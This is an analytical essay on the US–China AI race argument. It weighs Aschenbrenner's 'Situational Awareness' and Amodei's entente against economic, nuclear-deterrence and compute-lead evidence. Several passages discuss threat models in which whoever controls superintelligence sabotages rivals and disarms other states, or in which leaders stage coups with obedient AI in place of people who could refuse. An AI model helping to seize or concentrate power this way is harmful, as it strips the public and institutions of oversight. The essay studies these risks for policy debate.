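# The US–China AI race argument and the risk of one state dominating the world

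## How AI could let one state dominate the others

Proponents of the US–China AI race argument hold that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could gain lasting power over all the others, so the United States and its allies must get there before China. The two best-known versions, both from 2024, are "Situational Awareness", a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain an AI lead and trade its benefits for cooperation. Critics reply that racing makes war, loss of control over AI and concentrated power more likely.

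Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. This is the usual explanation of how a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. Compute means the advanced chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly US limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

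Stripped of detail, the argument has four steps:

1. AI will soon bring enormous power.
2. The first state to have it could dominate the others.
3. A dictatorship must not be that state.
4. So the democracies must stay ahead.

AI might transform the economy without letting its first owner dominate, for example if every large state gets it within a year or so. Even if the first owner could dominate, staying ahead is only one way to keep a dictatorship from doing so. Another would be a verified agreement that nobody builds superintelligence yet, if states could reach one. Many writers still go straight to the conclusion that democracies should stay ahead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper about data centers, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies "have a narrow window to pull ahead".

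### Two routes to dominance

The more familiar route to dominance is military. A state with superintelligence could do decades of weapons research in a short time, break into its rivals' networks and build robotic forces faster than its rivals could respond. At the extreme, it would have a decisive military advantage, one so great that a rival could not defend itself even with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner compares the gap to that between the two sides in the 1991 Gulf War. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious obstacle to gaining such an advantage.

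A state could also come to dominate by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking a treaty. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that AI lets a state with 26% of world output, about the American share, grow 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's would rise each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. Since that ratio starts at 26 to 74, the state would match the rest of the world's combined output in about four and a half years. After ten years it would produce about 78% of the world's output, even though the rest of the world would be a third richer than at the start.

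The leader in this example wins because it alone has the fast growth rate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the stronger claim that size alone could be enough. Today output grows roughly exponentially, and two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change that by letting a state turn output directly into more labor, in the form of AI workers and robots, which would then produce more output. In Forethought's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so output follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and its relative lead widens even if both sides have identical technology. For one country to end up with nearly all of the world's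 output, output would eventually have to double every couple of years or faster. Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration from AGI.

### What would stop one state from outgrowing the rest

If countries outside the United States trade freely with one another, they grow as a single unit with about 75% of world output, and in Forethought's model the larger unit wins. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to win alone. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half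 of world output, so a bloc is much closer to being able to dominate than a single country is.

Physical bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. No country makes every part of an advanced chip alone, and an America cut off from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, would have to rediscover much of what that company knows. Forethought replies that ending trade would hurt every country. If a sudden end to trade cut all countries' output to a third, a leader with more than half of the world economy would still have more than half. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms, or decouple gradually. This could work in theory, but it depends on a government accepting a deep recession for the sake of its relative position, or at least persuading others that it would.

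Forethought acknowledges that copying is the strongest objection to the argument. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, steal it, reverse-engineer it or train their own models on its outputs. In the illustration above, if the rest of the world learns to grow at 30% after three years, the leader's share levels off at about 41%. Forethought expects a great deal of copying by default, because an American AI company would make the most money by selling its AI's advice to, say, German factories, which have the machines and the workers. The new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the US richer, against the wishes of its own companies.

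The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. If that is right, it suggests that followers who learn from the leader's outputs can stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. This could happen if a small group seized power at home and used obedient AI to run the economy, or if a bloc of the United States and its allies extended the present chip controls into a wider denial of AI to authoritarian states. Members of such a bloc would have reason to fear being outgrown by their own partners. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of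 the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, though it may not be strong enough to do so.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leading state used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a state that was far ahead for a decade could claim most of the rest before others reached space. It is unclear whether it could claim a larger share of these resources than its share of world output. But even if it claimed only a proportional share while producing 90% of world output, it would still hold 90% of those resources after the others had caught up in technology.

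### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. If developers can make an AGI reliably follow instructions, someone has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board would soon be the only group controlling superintelligence. It might use that control to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. Whether to give power back would be the board's choice.

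How likely this is depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how little it relies on outsiders. Forethought says only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. It also depends on who owns the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state can monitor it and take it over. A single state's project is harder to restrain, though other countries could demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A consortium of states is harder still to restrain, because it could contain the entire chip supply chain.

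Forethought nonetheless prefers a consortium, because several governments can stop one another from turning the project into an autocracy. Only democracies could join, under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after some years. Votes would be weighted but fixed, because votes by population would encourage states to multiply their digital citizens. Part of the case for excluding other countries comes from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Outsiders would get large benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty was safe. Without those, they would have strong reasons to steal the model, skimp on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought's note, which it describes as work in progress, doesn't resolve the problem that outsiders would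 be least able to constrain the kind of consortium that best protects its members from one another.

### How the race framing entered US policy

American talk of an AI race took off in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's investigation of industry lobbying, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they called for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts.

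Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm whether or not a race was under way, by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and by raising the risk of conflict.

The race framing became policy under President Biden. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the administration imposed sweeping limits on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, officials increasingly accepted that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. President Trump's officials kept the race framing but defined winning differently, and several of them doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, then the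 White House AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

The race framing has been used to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites the race to argue for keeping chips from China, and Nvidia cites it to argue for selling them. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would give China the lead. None of this proves the argument wrong, and Transformer grants that some of its advocates sincerely believe it. (Transformer also discloses that its main funder backed two of the think tanks it credits with shaping Biden's policy.) Transformer's evidence about China is more damaging to the argument. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which a state-run AGI project would require. Proponents can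 answer that Beijing may change course once the power of AI is clear, as Aschenbrenner predicts. That is possible, but the argument would then rest on a forecast of China's behavior rather than on what China is doing now.

### The American lead and the chip rules

Evaluators usually state the American lead in months. A Chinese model is seven months behind if it matches what the best American model could do seven months earlier. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

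Measurements from later in 2026 are patchier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber skills. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The gap looked much smaller in late October on a general index from the private firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth, three points behind the top American model, according to 박's Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch's index from 169 to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Informed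 guesses of the American lead that autumn range from about six months, by former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), to six to nine months, by the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

On the economic route, a seven-month lead makes little difference unless growth is accelerating. If the rest of the world in the earlier illustration also starts growing at 30% a year, seven months after the leader, the leader's share of world output rises from 26% to 29% and stops. (The delay between whole economies could be longer than the delay between AI models.) A seven-month lead could be decisive only if an intelligence explosion, or something close to it, happened within those months.

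Compute may be a better measure of the American lead than months of research progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American compute advantage at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months of research. As AI takes over the work of AI researchers, a country with more chips can run more of these AI researchers and more experiments at once.

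That advantage rests partly on export controls, which the US government has loosened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its presumption of denial for sales to China of chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. It kept that presumption for more powerful chips. Limits on chipmaking equipment also hold back China's own production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and considers it unlikely to catch up by 2030. China has plenty of electricity for data centers but too few good chips to fill them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia has about 7%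 of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, and expects it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

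## Aschenbrenner's case for an American victory in "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness", and he later founded an investment fund of the same name. The essays argue that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 and that the states that have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Aschenbrenner thought many people in the field had dismissed China too early, and that it could still catch up by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

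Aschenbrenner worries as much about what a dictator could do at home as about conquest abroad. Robots could replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise rebel, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty, so a dictatorship might never end. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case doesn't depend on American values being better. He wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. He therefore argues that the United States has to win, with a large enough lead to build superintelligence carefully.

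### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that technology doesn't have to be miraculous to give a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

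Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of technology, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. By the same arithmetic, the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured would equal about six years. He thinks even a few months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast, because one side might have superhuman hackers able to shut down its rival's armed forces while the rival still had roughly human-level AI.

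Unlike Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome those too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He writes that a state with a couple of years' lead could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

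### Could a lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after an attack. To remove that ability, an attacker must destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once, cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will make this possible, as they explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that expanded on their *Foreign Affairs* article. Submarines are the hardest target because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam those sensors or play recordings of a submarine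 through underwater loudspeakers. Finding most of the fleet wouldn't be enough, since a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

Many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive its missile launchers faster. These measures only have to create doubt, because an attacker needs near certainty.

On missile defense, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles. At that rate, ten of every thousand nuclear warheads would get through. Defending a continent is much harder than defending a small country. Interceptors would have less than 30 minutes to distinguish real warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound from decoys that cost less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost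 $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. The political scientist James Fearon cites Aschenbrenner in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. He also complains that the debate has no rules, and that no defense can count if one side may answer every countermeasure by imagining a new ability.

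Fearon's best argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which involves thousands of steps that all have to work the first time. Even a very intelligent planner would struggle to tell a president how likely it was to succeed. If he is right, growing enormously rich wouldn't bring a state dominance either. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, and they still can't safely invade the North.

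Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed defense of a claim like Aschenbrenner's. He argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But if AI engineers cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender wins. A state with that advantage could afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could also cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a leader less reluctant to strike. Pimpale thinks military costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s.

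Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold fall in costs look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks components could get much cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. The bigger problem is that the rival's costs have to stay high for years. If China keeps getting comparable AI within a year of the US, its missiles will get cheaper too, unless a shortage of chips stops it from running enough AI engineers.

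The skeptics' case also has a weakness, because AI might improve too quickly for rivals to respond. Lalwani accepts that a very fast jump in AI ability "could really change the calculus". Rivals would see large numbers of new ocean sensors or missile interceptors in time to respond, but they might not notice if American AI suddenly got much better at analyzing the satellite images and intercepted signals that the United States already collects. To disarm a rival, a president would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on a system that had never been used in war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

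Aschenbrenner's nuclear claim holds only if AI improves faster than rivals can hide, move and multiply their weapons. That could happen, but without it a lead of a year or two wouldn't be enough. In the RAND study *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a policy that doesn't depend on whether AI improves that fast. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

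### Why a lead might buy safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead so that developers have time to slow down. During an intelligence explosion, they may be unable to tell whether they can trust their newest systems, and he suggests they might need to delay by six months to find out. Developers with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but those with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so he expects they wouldn't stop at all.

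*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports an estimated 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. That is about as much progress as there was from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story, to ChatGPT. A government that could fall that far behind by losing four months would find it very hard to pause.

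The arithmetic assumes that the rival neither speeds up nor steals the leader's models, that six months is enough to solve the problem, and that the leader will choose to use its lead for safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if a government presents its AGI project to the public as a way to beat China, it will find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. Aschenbrenner wants leaders who believe that losing would be catastrophic but are willing to give up a quarter of a two-year lead, or nearly all of a seven-month one, because some safety measurements look ambiguous. Some leaders might manage both, but he gives little reason to expect it.

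### No treaty now, a deal later

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a treaty in which both countries agree to go slowly "fanciful". He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also understand that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up. It would fear a "breakout", in which the other side secretly starts a crash program and reaches superintelligence first, and it would be tempted to attempt one itself.

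Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness as total nuclear disarmament. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first state to cheat could threaten all the others with a handful of bombs. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were more stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more.

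This argument is only as strong as his claim that a few months' lead would be decisive. If China could still destroy American cities after the United States had broken out, breaking out would gain the United States less, and the treaty would be easier to keep. Anyone who finds Fearon persuasive on deterrence should therefore be less worried about cheating. (Verification that gave early warning of a breakout would also help.)

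Aschenbrenner wants the United States to seek an agreement once it is clearly going to win. It would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. He models this on Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and on the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He calls this approach "the only path that's been shown to work".

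The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than Aschenbrenner suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the time the nonproliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, five states had nuclear weapons. American leadership helped limit how many more states got the bomb, but it didn't stop the main rival. Aschenbrenner's deal would also require China to trust a promise from a state that could break it without fear of punishment. And China would have to wait for the offer through the period he considers most dangerous, when each side has "tremendous" incentives to strike first and might try to destroy the other's data centers.

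### The Project

Aschenbrenner doesn't think companies can win this race alone. In "The Project", a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects something short of outright nationalization, perhaps an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers that own the data centers.

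Security is his main reason. He doubts that any private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and he thinks the American lead disappears if China can copy them. He also expects decisions during an intelligence explosion to resemble decisions in war, with unclear evidence and no time for ordinary regulation. Although he argues for The Project, he says his main claim is a prediction that the government will step in, and that the open questions are when and how competently.

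Aschenbrenner relies mostly on safeguards the United States already has. Courts, laws and the Constitution have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, and generals can refuse illegal orders. The original Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. To avoid repeating this, he suggests Senate confirmation for The Project's key officials. He would also bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members as partners, on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that agreement, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without both sides' consent.

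He tells people who fear so much government power that the private alternative is worse. He warns that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that unvetted employees might misuse the technology without anyone noticing. He adds that special arrangements for governing AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", an apparent reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. He argues that society doesn't control nuclear weapons by giving several companies their own arsenals, and shouldn't try to control superintelligence that way.

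In a footnote to this reply, Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help to seize power, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true inside The Project, which creates a problem for the rest of his case. Davidson and colleagues point out that soldiers who refuse to join coups, officials who resign and employees who expose wrongdoing have always limited what leaders can do. Leaders who replace those people with AI systems loyal to them personally no longer need anyone's consent. A general's right to refuse an illegal order offers no protection if the order goes to robots that can't refuse. Aschenbrenner sees this danger when he writes about China, but he trusts American institutions to prevent it at home, even though AI would have replaced many of the people who make those institutions work.

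Davidson and colleagues recommend having several independent suppliers of military AI and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They would avoid a single national project unless it was needed to reduce other risks. If one went ahead, they would want legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee it, and they would want its best models shared with several independent bodies. The officials running The Project would have security reasons to resist sharing the models, since each additional copy could be stolen.

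It is uncertain whether a single project would help in the race. Combining American compute could lengthen the lead, and one project might be easier to guard than several. But Forethought warns that centralization could also slow American work through bureaucracy, encourage China to centralize too, and create a more tempting target for spies. China might even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would be worse than several, mainly because of the power it would concentrate, but it might change its mind if a central project were the only kind that could be made secure.

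Forethought also disputes that centralization is inevitable. The government can work closely with several competing companies, as it does with defense contractors, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin fits that arrangement well. He and Forethought mainly disagree about whether to merge the companies. Keeping several companies under strict government security would give him much of what he wants from The Project and preserve some rivals who could expose abuses. It would also leave American companies racing one another, which he hopes to end.

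Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a centralized project safer, without taking a side on whether to centralize. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and people with safety concerns could use a protected channel that has to resolve their complaints. These measures would bring back some of the people who can say no, but only if the project kept enough human staff who understood what the AI systems were doing.

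### What has happened since 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as a sign that the government may seek more control over AI as it recognizes the technology's importance to national security. Two years later, Congress hasn't created such a program, and private companies still build the leading American models.

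The nearest thing to The Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. He directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one AI platform to speed up science. The order didn't merge the AI companies or make AGI the goal, so the mission has little in common with The Project besides the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

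Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been more accurate than his political ones. He expected AI to surpass people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it has. By June 2026, Pimpale could point to OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics. Aschenbrenner also expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find serious software vulnerabilities, and in 2026 the government began intervening in the release of the most powerful models.

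Aschenbrenner's forecast about Chinese chips looks wrong so far. He thought China had a good chance of making adequate AI chips in large numbers within a few years, and that electricity would limit the largest data centers more than chips would. But China has been short of chips, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Beijing also has not begun the all-out state effort that he told Americans to plan for.

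Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028, so it isn't overdue yet. He expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. If the companies are still separate at the end of 2028, he will have been wrong about the prediction he called his main claim.

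## Amodei's coalition of democracies, from 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei published his plan a few months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. Both men want democracies to build the most powerful AI first and then offer their rivals a deal, and they cite Atoms for Peace as a model. But Amodei would rely on a coalition of governments working with private developers. He runs one of the companies that The Project would absorb. He uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI, meaning AI that surpasses top experts in most fields and runs in millions of copies, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

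### The entente

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expects AI to improve health almost as a matter of course, but he sees no such tendency toward peace or democracy. Better surveillance and propaganda might even favor dictators. His "current guess" at a remedy is an "entente" of democracies, which would work roughly like this:

1. Secure the supply chain for advanced chips and scale up AI quickly.
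2. Block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
3. Use the resulting lead to gain military superiority.
4. Offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.
5. Isolate the remaining adversaries until they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He credits the strategy to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American research organization. The physicist Max Tegmark also links the word "entente" to RAND in his attack on the strategy, *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

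The fifth step is the hardest to believe, because China's leaders would be giving up the competition to a coalition that hoped its technology would help people overthrow governments like theirs. Amodei wants democracies to provide AI services that autocracies can't censor, and he imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

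Amodei doesn't say which countries would belong. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) sketched a small club of American allies that would control the AI supply chain. It would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which have key roles in making chips. It would exclude Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and India. Since India is the world's largest democracy, a club chosen to control chips may not be the best one for promoting democracy.

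### One AI power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls still mattered even if DeepSeek had built R1 cheaply, because cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. When a discovery halves the cost of reaching a given level of ability, developers spend the savings on a smarter model. He guessed that such discoveries were cutting costs about fourfold a year, but still expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

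DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers might hide a purchase of that size, but not one of $10 billion or $100 billion. He concluded that well-enforced export controls would decide which of two worlds came about. In a "unipolar" world, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and they might use it to build better AI and make a temporary lead last. In a "bipolar" world, China would have it too. Amodei doubted the balance would last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and already had a huge industrial base.

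Amodei added that he wanted to keep China from military dominance, but not from better medicine or science. Export controls can't cleanly separate military uses from civilian ones, because the same chips can run a model for drug discovery or one for planning a drone attack.

Amodei's view of self-improving AI also changed. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine. By January 2026 he thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own within one or two years. He had originally seen a lead as a way to bargain with adversaries, but now he also feared that the first country to build such AI might gain a "runaway advantage".

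### Limits on democracies

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), ranks those who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, other undemocratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies fourth. Like Davidson and colleagues, he worries that AI could let a democratic government do without the people who now restrain it. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who trusts the existing safeguards, he wants new limits on what democracies may do.

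Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defense except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He notes that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then work out each citizen's loyalties. He would support new laws to prevent such abuses, or even a constitutional amendment. He would allow fully autonomous weapons, with safeguards, because democracies may need them to defend themselves.

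Amodei is much less restrained about what democracies may do abroad. He wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he hopes a dominant coalition could limit how autocracies use AI on their own people. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a state with powerful AI. All of this would look to the Chinese government much like the threat Amodei fears from China.

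Amodei sees no way to persuade autocracies to stop developing AI, though he thinks a narrow agreement on biological weapons has some chance. Instead, he would use export controls to delay autocracies for a few years, and democracies could spend some of that time on safety, much as Aschenbrenner suggests. He doesn't think the delay could last longer, because he expects China to eventually make its own advanced chips.

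### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turned this into a target. The company argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It estimated the lead at the time to be at least several months. The argument depends on China's shortage of chips. The paper cites one analysis that Huawei's output of computing power will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

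Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up in two other ways. They train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they smuggle in chips or use data centers abroad. For example, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic wants the US government to close these loopholes, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

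An 11-fold advantage in compute probably wouldn't produce the longer lead by itself. Parrack estimates that the United States already has a 9-fold advantage, yet Chinese models have usually been only seven or eight months behind. (The two ratios may not count the same chips.) Most of the extra lead would have to come from stopping distillation, which is hard to do while selling the same models to hundreds of millions of people.

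Anthropic has a commercial interest here because Chinese models compete with its own, but it has also turned away business. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said Anthropic was the only leading developer to refuse service to companies anywhere in the world with majority owners in China or other restricted regions.

The paper avoids calling the competition a "race", since that could suggest "there is a finish line". Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who has the best models, who adopts them fastest, whose technology the rest of the world uses, and which countries stay politically stable. On this view, China could gain an advantage with slightly worse models if it adopted them faster. Yet Anthropic also says the chance to secure a lead may soon pass, because more compute produces better AI, which then helps build its own successor. That feedback would give the competition a finish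 line if it were strong enough to make a lead permanent.

### An open coalition

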